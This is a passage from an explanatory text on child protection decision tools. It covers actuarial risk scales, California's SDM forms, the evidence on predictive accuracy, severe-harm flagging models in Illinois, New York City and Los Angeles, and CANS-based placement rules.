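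At a hearing, the judge may have information the investigator lacked. The grandmother might testify that she has taken three months' leave, and the judge might send the children home on condition that she lives with them. The agency's records would then show an "unsafe" finding without a lasting removal, even though the worker followed the form correctly and the judge had good reason to decide differently. To distinguish this from a worker's failure to act, an agency needs separate, dated records of the worker's finding, any emergency removal and the judge's order.

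## Scoring a family's longer-term risk after an investigation

Once an investigator has judged whether the children are safe, the agency has to decide whether to close the case or keep working with the family. The safety finding often doesn't settle this, because some families that workers find safe will be investigated again within a year or two. An agency that can't offer services to all of them needs a way to choose, and many use an actuarial risk assessment.

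### How researchers build a point scale

Researchers start with families the agency investigated several years ago, because the records already show what happened to them afterward. In an invented state with 2,000 such families, the researchers choose a new investigation within two years as the target outcome and find that 500 families (25 percent) had one. Then, for each fact in the old files, they compare how often families with and without it were investigated again.

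| Fact in the file | Families with it | New investigation, with it | New investigation, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier neglect investigation | 800 | 40 percent | 15 percent |
| Child under two | 600 | 33 percent | 22 percent |
| Rented home | 1,000 | 26 percent | 24 percent |

Families with an earlier neglect investigation are much more likely to be investigated again, and having a child under two raises the likelihood by less. Renting makes almost no difference, so the researchers drop it. They also test the factors together, since two of them may carry the same information. For instance, homelessness might be associated with new investigations only because homeless parents are more likely to have been investigated before. It would then add nothing to a scale that already counts earlier investigations.

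Next, the researchers assign points in small whole numbers, because a caseworker may have to add up the score by hand. The AFST can use precise weights for 126 variables because software does the calculation. In this example, an earlier neglect investigation might add 2 points and a child under two might add 1. The researchers total the points for all 2,000 families and look for cut-offs that split the families into groups with clearly different rates of new investigations.

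The last step is validation. Like the AFST's developers, the researchers test the result on families whose data were not used to build it, in this case another 2,000.

| Risk level | Families in each sample | New investigation, first sample | New investigation, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 8 percent | 10 percent |
| Moderate | 800 | 18 percent | 21 percent |
| High | 500 | 36 percent | 34 percent |
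| Very high | 200 | 68 percent | 56 percent |

The rates of new investigation are closer together in the second sample, because some of the original fit was luck. They still rise with each risk level, so the agency can use the scale to rank groups of families. The scale is much less informative about any one family. In the second sample, 88 of the 200 families at the top level had no new investigation.

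### California's family risk assessment

California's SDM family risk assessment has the same four levels, which reflect how likely a household is to come to the agency's attention again for alleged abuse or neglect in the next 12 to 24 months. The scale is based on research on families with substantiated or inconclusive allegations, which examined which characteristics went with later investigations, substantiated findings and placements.

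A worker completes the form after the safety assessment and a finding on the allegation, but before deciding whether to open a case. The form is due within 30 days of the worker's first meeting with the family. California requires it when the finding is "substantiated" or "inconclusive" and recommends it when the allegation is unfounded. Each form covers one household, so the worker completes two if a child lives in two homes and there are allegations in both.

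Some items, such as the number of earlier investigations, come straight from the records, while others require the worker to make a judgment using written definitions. The answers produce two totals, one for neglect and one for abuse, because the facts that predict one don't necessarily predict the other. Each total is converted to a risk level using its own cut-offs, and the household gets the higher of the two levels.

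With a supervisor's approval, the worker can then raise the level, but not lower it, through two kinds of override. A policy override moves the family to "very high" in any of four situations that the agency considers grave because of what happened or how vulnerable the child is. It applies to cases like the one in the first section, in which a father with no record had just broken a baby's arm. A discretionary override raises the level by one step when the worker knows of something that the items don't cover, and the worker must write down the reason.

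Finally, the worker combines the risk level with the latest safety decision:

| Final risk level | Safe | Safe with plan | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate | Close | Open a case | Open a case |
| High or very high | Refer to services or open a case | Open a case | Open a case |

The risk level changes the basic recommendation only for safe families. It doesn't justify removing a child, because workers may choose placement outside the home only when a safety threat remains unresolved. In open cases, the level also guides how often a worker should see the family.

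A worker can depart from the recommendation by recording the reason. The reason might be that a high-risk family has declined voluntary services and the agency does not plan to go to court, or that the family is already getting suitable help from a community organization.

### A household near a cut-off

Suppose a worker has investigated a neglect report about a mother and her fourteen-month-old son, who are homeless and sleeping at a shelter. The shelter is warm, the boy is healthy, and the worker finds him safe. The mother has a mental health problem, a history of drug use and an arrest on her record. The agency investigated her for neglect once before and opened a case, which it later closed.

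In a draft revision of California's scale, these facts add up to 7 points for neglect, which is high, and 4 for abuse, which is moderate. (A county would have to use the points in its current manual, which may differ from the draft.) Homelessness and the arrest together account for 2 of the 7 neglect points, and without them the result changes:

| | With the housing and arrest points | Without them |
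|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 7, high | 5, moderate |
| Abuse | 4, moderate | Moderate or lower |
| Household's level | High | Moderate |
| Recommendation if the boy is safe | Refer to services or open a case | Close |
| Recommendation if he is safe with a plan | Open a case | Open a case |

Neither of these facts describes how she looks after her son. California's hotline criteria don't count a family's poverty as neglect, but here the lack of a home helps to open a case. Both rules can stand because the hotline criteria define what the agency should investigate, while risk items are included because they are associated with later contact with the agency.

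Families in shelters, though, live among staff who may have to report suspected neglect, so some of their higher risk of later contact may come from closer observation. The housing points could therefore accurately predict another investigation and still overstate the danger to the boy.

The extra points benefit the mother if the county can help her find an apartment, but if it can offer only a parenting class and a monthly visit, they mostly lead to supervision.

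Workers can override the risk level only by raising it, so a worker who thinks that an old shoplifting arrest is irrelevant can't lower the level she gets with a score of 7. If she had scored 5, a worried worker could have raised her level from moderate to high.

She also can't do much about several of her other points. The earlier investigation and case will stay on her record, and she can only wait for her son to turn two. Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, note that most tools concentrate on static facts like these, which makes them less useful for following a family over time. Once a case is open, agencies use a separate reassessment for that.

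### Do point scales predict better than expert forms?

Researchers have argued so long and so sharply over whether actuarial or consensus-based tools better assess risk that the dispute is known as the "risk assessment wars." In an influential early comparison, *Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems*, Baird and Wagner (2000) tested the actuarial SDM scale against two consensus-based systems, one from Washington State and one from California, with about 900 families for each. They judged each system mainly by how well it sorted families into groups with different rates of later maltreatment, and concluded that the actuarial approach was more accurate.

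Baird and Wagner were testing their employer's product against its rivals, since they worked for the National Council on Crime and Delinquency (now Evident Change), which developed SDM. Their test also suited actuarial scales, whose developers choose items and cut-offs to separate families by later outcomes. Experts who write a consensus form may also want it to help workers understand a family's problems, which the test did not measure.

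The same researchers and two more colleagues also studied reliability in *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services* (Baird, Wagner and colleagues, 2001). Raters using each of the systems, including the actuarial one, varied in the risk levels they assigned. The researchers wrote that safety decisions at the time depended heavily on which worker a family got, and they called some of those decisions "completely indefensible."

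Later studies that Hall cites suggest that actuarial scales may still be more consistent than consensus forms. Two workers who check the same database should count the same number of earlier investigations, but they may disagree about whether a mother's low mood after a birth is a mental health problem. Near a cut-off, a one-point difference can change the recommendation.

Two meta-analyses have since pooled the research on accuracy. Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge (2017) found an average AUC of 0.681, with actuarial tools more accurate than every other kind. Zhu and colleagues used much the same method on 28 studies covering 136,700 children and families and found almost the same average, 0.686, but they ranked a third category, structured clinical judgment, first. In this approach, the items come from research literature and the worker draws the conclusion.

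| Kind of tool | Average AUC | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical judgment | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Actuarial | 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Consensus-based | 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.67 |

(Zhu and colleagues give the intervals on another statistical scale, and the table converts them to AUC.) The difference between actuarial and consensus-based tools wasn't statistically significant, partly because few researchers have tested consensus-based tools. The pooled estimate for those tools draws on only eight results, and its interval includes an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

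The lead for structured clinical judgment is less certain than it appears. Zhu and colleagues put a Minnesota study of an SDM risk assessment in that category, although SDM's risk scale is actuarial. That study, with 15,100 families, was the largest in the category. Two others tested a Dutch tool on families in general, not on families already under suspicion. Zhu and colleagues also list only seven studies in this category but count ten in their results. The ranking may still be right, but this evidence is too weak to justify replacing an actuarial scale.

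An average AUC of 0.686 is "poor" by the rule of thumb Hall uses and "medium" by the one in Zhu's paper. The invented scale, which has an AUC of 0.69 in the second sample, better illustrates what that means in practice. A tool with a similar AUC can identify a group of families with five or six times the risk of another group and still be wrong about many individual families.

Researchers on several sides of this literature have a stake in the answer. Van der Put has helped develop Dutch actuarial tools, and studies she led appear four times in Zhu's list. A 2015 review by Bartelink and colleagues found mixed results for actuarial tools, and van der Put's team objected that it had left out too many studies. Bartelink's team replied that they had never claimed clinical judgment was better, only that workers should know the limits of their tools and of their own judgment. California's scale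 has comparatively good support. According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2012 review of 13 tools by Barlow and colleagues found some evidence for that scale and little for the rest.

On balance, the research favors actuarial scales over consensus forms for predicting later contact with the agency, by a margin that is still uncertain.

A more accurate scale may also make no difference to children. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Structured Decision Making Risk Assessment* compares outcomes for children who entered the system before and after the state replaced a consensus-based risk assessment with SDM's. It reports an effect size of −0.006, with a standard error of 0.015 (p = 0.692). The group assessed with SDM included nearly 18,000 children, so more than a tiny effect on the outcome measured is unlikely.

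The estimate comes from a single 2011 study of whether the new tool reduced racial disproportionality, and the institute warns against applying it to SDM elsewhere. Still, the result is plausible, because workers may have been making much the same choices as before, or the services may not have helped much.

Washington has kept the SDM scale and also uses it to monitor its own decisions. The *Safe Reduction Dashboard* (2025) from DCYF, the state's child welfare department, shows that the share of cases leading to a placement fell from 8.1 percent in 2019 to 5.3 percent in 2024, while re-referrals rose from 19.7 to 23.7 percent. The department tracks both figures separately for lower-risk and higher-risk cases. This is a sensible use of the risk levels because fewer placements among low-risk families would be an improvement, but more re-referrals among high-risk families left at home might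 be a problem.

### Keeping a scale up to date

A risk scale fitted to one state's families may not suit another's, or the same state's ten years later. Minnesota began using SDM in some counties in 1999, with Michigan's risk scale unchanged, and all its counties were using SDM by the end of 2003. According to the *2017 Supplemental Item Report* (2017), the state planned to have workers record risk factors in the field and then test whether the classification was valid and equitable for Minnesota. It ran those tests in 2006 and 2010, so for several years workers classified families with a scale that nobody had tested in the state.

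California revalidates its scale every five to seven years. The form includes a few unscored supplemental items, which workers answer for every family so that researchers can later check whether any of them would improve the scale. Without these items, researchers could test only the facts that the agency already collected.

By the time a scale is revalidated, the agency has been acting on its risk levels, which creates the problem that the ACLU researchers raised about the AFST. Effective help for high-risk families will make the scale look less accurate than it was, while closer monitoring of them will make it look more accurate. Researchers can reduce the problem by accounting for which families had an open case, but they can't eliminate it.

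Evident Change usually has a hand in these tests. In 2020 it worked with New Hampshire's child welfare agency on what Evident Change's *New Hampshire Child Welfare SDM Participatory Risk Validation Study* (2022) calls a participatory validation, in which people with a stake in the tool help to shape the work. Missouri is now going through a similar process. Missouri Department of Social Services' *Risk Assessment* page gives a timetable that begins in August 2025 and runs to September 2027:

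- The state sent its data to Evident Change in late 2025. By December, early findings had prompted talks about policy changes "needed to stabilize practice."
- Staff and outside groups took part in listening sessions in early 2026, and the state finished an interim policy in April.
- A workgroup was due to meet in November and December 2026 to review the current scale and compare possible replacements for accuracy, equity and practical usefulness.
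- State leaders will choose a model in early 2027, after which the state will adapt the definitions, train its staff and prepare its software.

The participatory method has a clear advantage, because caseworkers can point out that an item makes no sense in the field before it reaches the form. But the developer still analyzes the data, proposes the new models and certifies the finished tool. An agency could guard against bias by giving the same data to outside researchers. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* (Jenkins and Tilbury, 2024) tested an actuarial scale used in Queensland, Australia, and found that most of its items predicted a family's race better than they predicted a return to child protection.

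### How workers use the forms

*Strengthening the integration of actuarial risk assessment with clinical judgment* criticizes the older research on accuracy for ignoring how scores influence workers' thinking. It also argues that simply adding a needs assessment to the risk scale doesn't solve the problem.

For *What Counts?*, Bosk (2016) interviewed 35 child protection workers, observed their work and read state policies to see how SDM was affecting cases. Bosk concluded that the system probably overestimates risk, for two reasons. State policy tied the risk score to what happened next in a case and gave workers no formal way to lower it. The form also recorded whether a risk factor was present, but not whether it was related to the current report. A family could score high because it had several children, past complaints and a parent who had been maltreated in childhood, regardless of what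 the worker found at the home.

Bosk recommends letting workers lower the risk level as well as raise it, with a committee of experts to review the requests. The form would also record how each factor relates to the complaint.

An actuarial item can predict later outcomes even if it has no connection to the current maltreatment report. If workers scored only the factors they considered relevant, two workers would again reach different totals for the same family. Nobody would know what those totals predicted, because the researchers built the scale without that filter. An agency could instead have workers record relevance separately and leave the scoring unchanged.

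The complaint about overrides is harder to dismiss. If workers know things the items miss, some of those things must be reassuring. California's workers can close a high-risk family's case if they explain why, which partly answers the objection, but the high rating stays in the file. The best argument for not letting workers lower a score is that a wrongly lowered score could leave a child without help. An agency could test that by letting workers record the level they would have chosen, without acting on it, and checking later whether their lower ratings were right.

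One-way overrides also give workers a reason to adjust their answers. A worker who thinks a "high" rating is wrong can't override it, but can lower the score by deciding that a mother's past depression doesn't count as a mental health problem. An agency could check for this by plotting the total scores. Many families one point below the cut-off and very few one point above it would suggest that workers are adjusting answers.

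Consensus forms rely more on caseworkers' judgment. One example is the risk matrix that Washington's caseworkers used before SDM, which gave each family an overall rating from 0 to 5. A rating of 3 or more led to a full investigation with interviews, while a lower one led to a check of records and contacts that didn't require meeting the child. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) looked for disagreements between these ratings and the caseworkers' written notes, using data on 2,000 cases whose notes earlier researchers had coded.

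| Concern | Share of cases with a risk in the notes but none on the form | Share of cases with no risk in the notes but at least moderate risk on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Economic hardship | 27.2 percent | Not given |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0 percent | Not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6 percent | 3.7 percent |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3 percent | 45.4 percent |

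The same worker wrote the notes and filled in the form, and either could be the better account, so these aren't error rates. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a sexually abused child whose main caregiver is now protecting them. A worker might reasonably rate the abuse as high risk on the form and write in the notes that no danger remains. Even so, someone who read only the form would see many of these families differently from someone who read the notes.

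Saxena and colleagues then found that the main caregiver's cooperation with the agency was the item most strongly associated with a high overall rating. Each step toward "uncooperative" multiplied the odds of a higher-risk rating by about 1.5, other things equal, which would raise a 20 percent chance to about 28 percent. Workers who scored parents poorly on cooperation also tended to score them poorly on parenting skills and nurturance.

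Cooperation may deserve some weight, since a parent who won't open the door makes it harder to check on a child. But the same worker supplied both the cooperation score and the overall rating, so the connection between them shows what influenced workers' judgments, without establishing that uncooperative parents put children in more danger. A parent who is afraid of losing a child, or who has had bad dealings with the agency before, could seem hostile and be scored lower on warmth as well. Researchers building an actuarial scale would at least test whether cooperation predicted later maltreatment before giving it any points. But if they used old ratings like these, their test would still rely partly on workers' impressions of parents.

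## Flagging open investigations for extra review

An SDM risk level usually comes near the end of an investigation, and it helps a child only if somebody acts on it. In August 2016 an eleven-year-old boy died in Los Angeles County, allegedly from abuse or neglect by his mother. The county had investigated his family four times, and the SDM risk assessment rated the family high risk each time. Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety*, looked back at other children who had died, nearly died or suffered another critical incident. Among those with a high or very high risk level whose allegations the county hadn't substantiated, the county had opened a case for 5 children and hadn't opened one for 162.

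Some agencies now use a model to flag certain open investigations for review by a supervisor or specialist. The flag prompts an experienced person to read the file and ask, for instance, why nobody has phoned the child's doctor, but it doesn't settle anything about the family.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Developers often train these models to predict death or severe injury, which is rare even among children under investigation. Suppose an agency investigates 10,000 children, of whom 20 will suffer severe harm. Its model flags 60 percent of those 20 children and 5 percent of the rest.

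| | Severely harmed | Not severely harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 499 | 511 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 9,481 | 9,489 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Of the 511 flagged children, 12 suffer severe harm, so precision is about 2.3 percent and nearly 98 percent of flags are wrong. Yet a flagged child is about 28 times as likely to suffer severe harm as one without a flag. If the agency reviewed 511 children at random, it would expect to reach only one of the 20 who suffer severe harm.

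Whether such a flag is worth acting on depends on how the review affects the other 499 children. Suppose reviews prevent a quarter of the preventable harm, which spares 3 children. If each review takes three hours of a specialist's time and the family never notices, the agency spends about 510 hours per child spared, which seems well worth it. If the review also gets families a daycare place or drug treatment, many of the 499 benefit too. But if the same model, with the same precision, makes investigators nervous and they remove one in twenty of the children who would have been fine, the agency takes 25 children from their homes to spare 3.

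Los Angeles County ran into this problem with Project AURA, a model it tested with the software company SAS to predict tragic outcomes. By the end of the pilot in October 2014, the model had correctly identified 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829, a precision of 4.3 percent, nearly twice that of the invented model. Nash thought that so many false positives could overwhelm the agency, and the county dropped the project. This objection would be strong if each flag triggered a full investigation, but 4,000 flags might be manageable if each led only to a short file review and the county had enough reviewers.

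### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

Eckerd Connects, a child welfare nonprofit, developed Rapid Safety Feedback while it was a lead agency in Hillsborough County, Florida, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. The model compares current cases with past ones in which a child died or suffered severe maltreatment. Eckerd wants experienced staff trained in the model, not frontline caseworkers, to use the scores. These reviewers reexamine a case and work with the caseworker to make sure the child is not in danger.

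Illinois used the program to score children after a hotline allegation, with help from Eckerd's for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. The scores ran from 1 to 100 and covered the next two years. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software*, citing the Chicago Tribune, reports that 4,100 children received a "90 percent" probability of death or serious injury and 369 received "100 percent."

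Taken literally, the first figure means that about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would die or suffer serious injury within two years. In its *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects said that a score showed how closely a child matched the historical cases, not the child's chance of death or serious injury. It called the wording on the state's portal confusing and said it had corrected the wording as soon as it learned of the problem. The explanation is believable, because a child can closely resemble past victims and still be very unlikely to come to serious harm. But a worker who saw "100 percent" beside a child's name had no way to know that, and the label could easily have frightened someone into removing the child.

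Meanwhile, two children under two, Itachi Boyle and Semaj Crosby, died after repeated allegations, and the software had flagged neither of them. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much," the Associated Press (2017) reported. Two missed deaths don't prove that a model is useless, since the invented one above misses 8 children in 20. But Walker also said that the program hadn't predicted "any of the bad cases." If she was right, reviewers would have done better picking files at random, because the software had put thousands of children at the top of its scale without including any of those cases.

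Eckerd stood by the model and blamed the data, saying the department had admitted that the data contained multiple errors. The department's plans give this explanation some support. It wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and it was considering a change in the law to let it keep records of unproven allegations. A model can't count earlier reports that the state has discarded or failed to connect to the family. Still, the state could have discovered the problem by running the model on past cases before showing anyone a score.

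### New York City's severe-harm model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but can do an extra review, which it calls quality assurance, of only 200 or 300 a month. Since 2018 it has used a model to choose which cases get this review. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes the model based on internal documents, including a technical audit, that its reporters obtained through a records request.

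The model predicts severe harm to a child. ACS's analysts built it on cases from 2013 and 2014, using 279 variables. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* says instead that the training cases were from 2009 through 2017, and adds that consultants from two local universities helped. Some variables concern the child's history, such as injuries that caseworkers found earlier and the number and length of calls about the child. Others include the mother's age, the number of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the family's neighborhood.

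One variable records whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs, according to a sharply critical Defector article, *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing Summarizes the Last 30 Years of City Politics*. A mother who can't afford a winter coat for her child would get the same entry as one who won't buy it. The model could still predict well with this variable, but a reviewer would have to read the file to learn whether the parent was unable or unwilling.

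When the model flags a family, a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives, calling teachers, referring the family to services, or consulting clinical experts or the agency's family court lawyers. The review can therefore affect a family that doesn't know about the meeting, for example when an investigator calls a child's school again.

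The audit found that the model identified past cases of severe harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who had abused drugs or alcohol. It also reported that predictions about the flagged cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct." Because such harm is so rare, a model can be wrong about most of the families it flags and still be a better way to fill 300 review slots than a simple rule.

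Nobody knows whether the reviews protect children. An ACS spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that the agency hadn't studied their effect on cases, including on removals, and that designing an experiment to measure it wasn't feasible. The second claim is hard to accept, because researchers ran a randomized trial of the supervisors' score in Northampton County. ACS can't review every family anyway, so it could choose by lottery which cases near its cut-off score to review, and compare what happens to the children. It could leave the very highest scores out of the lottery.

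By 2026 ACS had six models, according to Defector. One forecasts caseloads by area for the coming year, and another predicts which families are likely to become homeless so that the agency can decide who gets one of its 100 housing vouchers. A false positive in the voucher model gives a voucher to a family that might have managed without it, while a false negative leaves another family homeless. A false positive in the severe-harm model, by contrast, may bring a family more questions from investigators.

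### The Los Angeles pilot

After AURA, Los Angeles County chose a more common target. Its current model predicts whether a child will enter foster care within 24 months of a referral. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) explains that community members preferred an outcome that involved the courts to one decided largely by the worker, such as substantiation. The developers trained the model on the county's referrals from 2016 and 2017 with LASSO, the method also used for the AFST. They used 292 variables, all from child welfare records, and left out race and geography.

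The model runs overnight on every new investigation. If a family falls in the top 10 percent and has a child aged ten or younger, staff see the label "enhanced support" but no number. Supervisors can then go through the family's history before the first visit, bring in a community organization early, or consult a manager at the start instead of the end. The county suggests such steps but doesn't require a fixed set. In the pilot offices, supervisors also got a one-page history for every open investigation, flagged or not.

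In the test data, 57 percent of flagged children entered foster care within 24 months, compared with 9 percent of the rest. The flagged children made up 41 percent of all who entered care. The AUC was 0.83. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026), an addendum to the first report, wrongly describes this as classifying 83 percent of cases correctly. The model classified about 88 percent of children correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 86 percent.

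The precision of 57 percent is far higher than New York's or AURA's mainly because foster care is much more common than severe harm. The county also wants to prevent deaths, so the developers checked the scores against 19 child homicides. The model would have flagged 10 of the 19 victims (53 percent) in an investigation before they died, compared with 9.9 percent of children who didn't die. With so few deaths, the true share could plausibly be about 30 to 75 percent. If the records had covered 100,000 children, the model would have flagged about 9,900 of them, including those 10, for a precision of 0.1 percent. A supervisor can therefore read the label as a fair warning that a child may enter foster care, but not as a prediction that the child will die.

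The pilot began in August 2021 in three regional offices: Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs. The county also computed the scores in its other offices without showing them to staff, which gave it a comparison group. Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) gives these results for flagged children in the first eleven months:

| Outcome | Pilot offices | Other offices | p-value |
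|---|---|---|---|
| Reported again | 17.7% | 22.2% | 0.004 |
| Entered foster care | 21.0% | 23.3% | 0.076 |
| Maltreatment substantiated | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.383 |
| New case opened, if none was open | 29.0% | 30.1% | 0.547 |

Flagged children in the pilot offices didn't enter foster care more often, which eases the main worry about burden. Unflagged children were re-reported at about the same rate in both groups of offices (10.4 and 10.1 percent), so the lower rate for flagged children probably isn't due to a general difference in how often people call the hotline. But the county's deputy directors had picked the pilot offices partly for their readiness, and an office with steady managers might have handled its hardest cases better even without a model.

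One worker complained about having to answer questions on a flagged referral twice a week, on top of a full caseload. Other workers valued having the family's history at the start.

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that deaths and near-deaths were 23 percent less common in the months after flagged investigations in the pilot offices than after similar investigations elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. Flagged families in the pilot offices also received more staff contacts and other services during the investigation, which is a plausible way for the flag to have helped.

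The addendum, which the model's developers wrote, doesn't give the number of deaths and near-deaths. In a simple comparison, the pilot offices would need roughly 65 of them among flagged children for a 23 percent fall to be statistically significant. Nash counted 475 across the whole county in about five years, and the three offices handle about a sixth of the county's investigated children, most of whom aren't flagged. So the evaluators probably used a more elaborate method. Without the counts and the method, it's hard to know how much to trust the 23 percent figure.

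The county decided in 2024 to keep the tool. By April 2026 it had extended the pilot to every regional office except West Los Angeles, which was due to start in late summer. Once that office starts, there will be no offices without the tool to compare against, but researchers could still use the staggered start dates to see whether deaths and near-deaths fell in each office after it joined.

### Using low scores to close investigations

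In July 2025 Los Angeles also began using the same model to flag low-scoring investigations. Under Enhanced Referral Review, staff in three offices re-examine investigations the hotline has just opened if they score in the bottom half, and can close them before anyone visits the family. To qualify, a referral must also meet several safety conditions, including no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse and no earlier substantiated allegation against an adult involved. In five months, 378 of the 2,005 investigations in those offices qualified.

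A mistaken flag here could leave a child in danger without a visit. All three offices found that the tool sometimes flagged neglect reports whose details plainly called for an investigation, typically because the family had little history and therefore a low score. County staff reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of 40 low-scoring investigations of Black families. They judged that the hotline had been right to send someone, even though none of the investigations led to a substantiated allegation or an open case. Many involved domestic violence, and many of the families needed follow-up.

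The county planned three months of monitoring from May 2026, including a check on later referrals. Harm is so rare that three months without a case would be weak evidence of safety. If 1 in 2,000 low-scoring children suffers severe harm, the county could close investigations of 400 children and have an 82 percent chance of seeing no such case. It would learn more by reading the files of the investigations it closes.

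### Secrecy and ownership

Agencies argue that busy workers miss warnings already present in families' histories. FREOPP, a policy research group, notes that reviews after a tragedy often turn up old referrals, emergency room visits and police calls that looked minor individually. A model can combine these records across every open investigation each night, which no supervisor could do. Critics reply that the records partly reflect whom officials have been watching. ACS's audit acknowledges "some implicit and systemic biases" in its data and calls geography a possible partial proxy for race. Kaufman responds that the agency compares the model's performance across racial groups and that staff make every decision. But a model could perform equally well across racial groups and still reflect closer monitoring of one group.

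The objection to proprietary models is that a vendor can keep even the agency from learning what drives a score. Nash raised it against AURA and against SDM, whose users suspected that hidden weights counted against poor families. The best reply is that an agency can still test a closed model on past cases. Nash recommended keeping SDM, partly because independent researchers had found it valid. Such a test can measure precision and recall, but a supervisor can't learn from it why the model flagged a particular family, or whether the score would drop if the family found an apartment. Los Angeles now owns its model and has published the full list of variables.

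Public ownership doesn't guarantee openness, however. ACS built its model in-house, and several lawyers and advocates who work on child welfare in the city first heard of it from The Markup. The agency doesn't tell families, their lawyers or even its caseworkers about a flag. It says that public oversight is unnecessary because its models only prioritize cases for review. That answer is inadequate because the review can go beyond the file. A specialist can order more interviews and a consultation with the agency's lawyers, so the public has good reason to ask how often that happens and what comes of it.

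In Los Angeles the dispute was over timing. NCCPR (2022), a group critical of child removals, accused the county of sneaking the model into three offices without giving the community a say. The county lists a community town hall in June 2021 and one for parents in July, both before the August launch. These meetings answer the charge of complete secrecy, but they may have come too late to change much. State officials had earlier advised against using a risk model at any specific decision point but said one might help direct services or manage staff. The county designed its pilot around that advice, though its newer use of low scores to help close investigations fits it less well.

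## Choosing a placement for a child

When a judge orders a removal, the agency has to decide what level of care the child needs and then find a home that can provide it. The levels range from ordinary foster homes, to foster homes where the parents have extra training, to group homes, to residential treatment. An agency can get one decision right and the other wrong. For example, it may rightly decide that a boy belongs in a family but choose foster parents who can't cope with him.

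### Why these tools rate needs instead of danger

Safety and risk tools describe what could happen to a child at home, so they are little help in choosing a placement once the child has been removed. Suppose an agency removes two brothers from their mother. The SDM risk assessment covers the whole household, so both boys have the same risk level. But the five-year-old sleeps through the night and likes everybody, while his fourteen-year-old brother hurts himself and has run away twice. The risk level doesn't show that they need different care.

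Certified caseworkers use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) scale, a consensus-based tool, to rate a child's needs and strengths. The version used in *The Impact of Placement Change on Sleep in Child Welfare* has 150 items, and caseworkers must repeat it every six months for children in out-of-home care. For each need, 0 means no sign of a problem, 1 means a past or possible problem to watch, 2 means a problem that calls for action, and 3 means one that calls for immediate or intensive action. Strengths are scored in the opposite direction, so 0 means a strong point that a plan can build on.

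A placement should meet a child's needs without disrupting the child's strengths. A girl whose one trusted adult is her swimming coach may do better in an average home near the pool than in an excellent one two counties away. Researchers have paid more attention to needs than to strengths. In their 2020 review of 50 papers, Saxena and colleagues found that 26 used children's behavioral or emotional needs as predictors and only 11 used their strengths.

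### From ratings to a level of care

Some states use and/or rules to turn assessment ratings into a recommendation. Wisconsin DCF's *Decision Support Model based on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths* describes rules that sort children aged 5 to 21 into six Levels of Need. The state's case-management software applies the rules, and the result is meant to inform but not determine the placement decision.

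Take an invented thirteen-year-old girl:

| Item | What the caseworker learned | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Low most days, has stopped seeing friends | 2 |
| Adjustment to trauma | Nightmares about her stepfather | 2 |
| Anger control | Shouts, but calms down | 1 |
| Self-injurious behavior | Has cut her arms this month | 2 |
| Runaway | Left home overnight twice this month | 2 |
| Intentional misbehavior | One suspension last year | 1 |
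| All other needs and risk behaviors | Nothing of concern | 0 |

A child reaches Level 3 with a rating of 2 or 3 on at least one of thirteen emotional and behavioral needs and on at least one of ten risk behaviors. The girl in this example meets both criteria. Developmental and other problems can also count toward Level 3.

Level 4 requires a further condition, such as a 3 for self-injury or suicide risk, a pregnancy, or any rating above 0 for fire setting, and she has none of these. Levels 5 and 6 mostly require two 3s or three 2s among the needs, and the same among the risk behaviors. She has only two 2s in each group, so her result is Level 3. A child who met none of these conditions would go to regular foster care, at Level 1 with a caregiver who already knew the child or at Level 2 without one.

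Small changes in the ratings can greatly change the placement. If the caseworker had heard about an old incident with matches and rated fire setting 1, the girl would be at Level 4. If the caseworker had rated her anger and misbehavior 2 instead of 1, she would have three 2s in each group. She would then meet the conditions for Level 5 and, because the lists overlap almost completely, for Level 6, which could move her from a foster home to a residential care center.

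The recommendation also depends on the state. *Use of the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS)* (2016) includes Illinois and Wisconsin among its example decision models. Under criteria that researchers have used in Illinois, a child aged 12 to 14 qualifies for a group home with two ratings of 2 among the emotional needs and two among the risk behaviors. The same girl, with the same ratings, would therefore get a recommendation for a group home in Illinois and Level 3 in Wisconsin. States can reasonably set different thresholds, but the two recommendations can't both be the best one for her.

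Neither set of rules uses any of the strengths, so the girl's recommended level would be the same with or without a devoted aunt and a place in the school orchestra. The caseworker can still use the strengths when planning services or choosing between homes.

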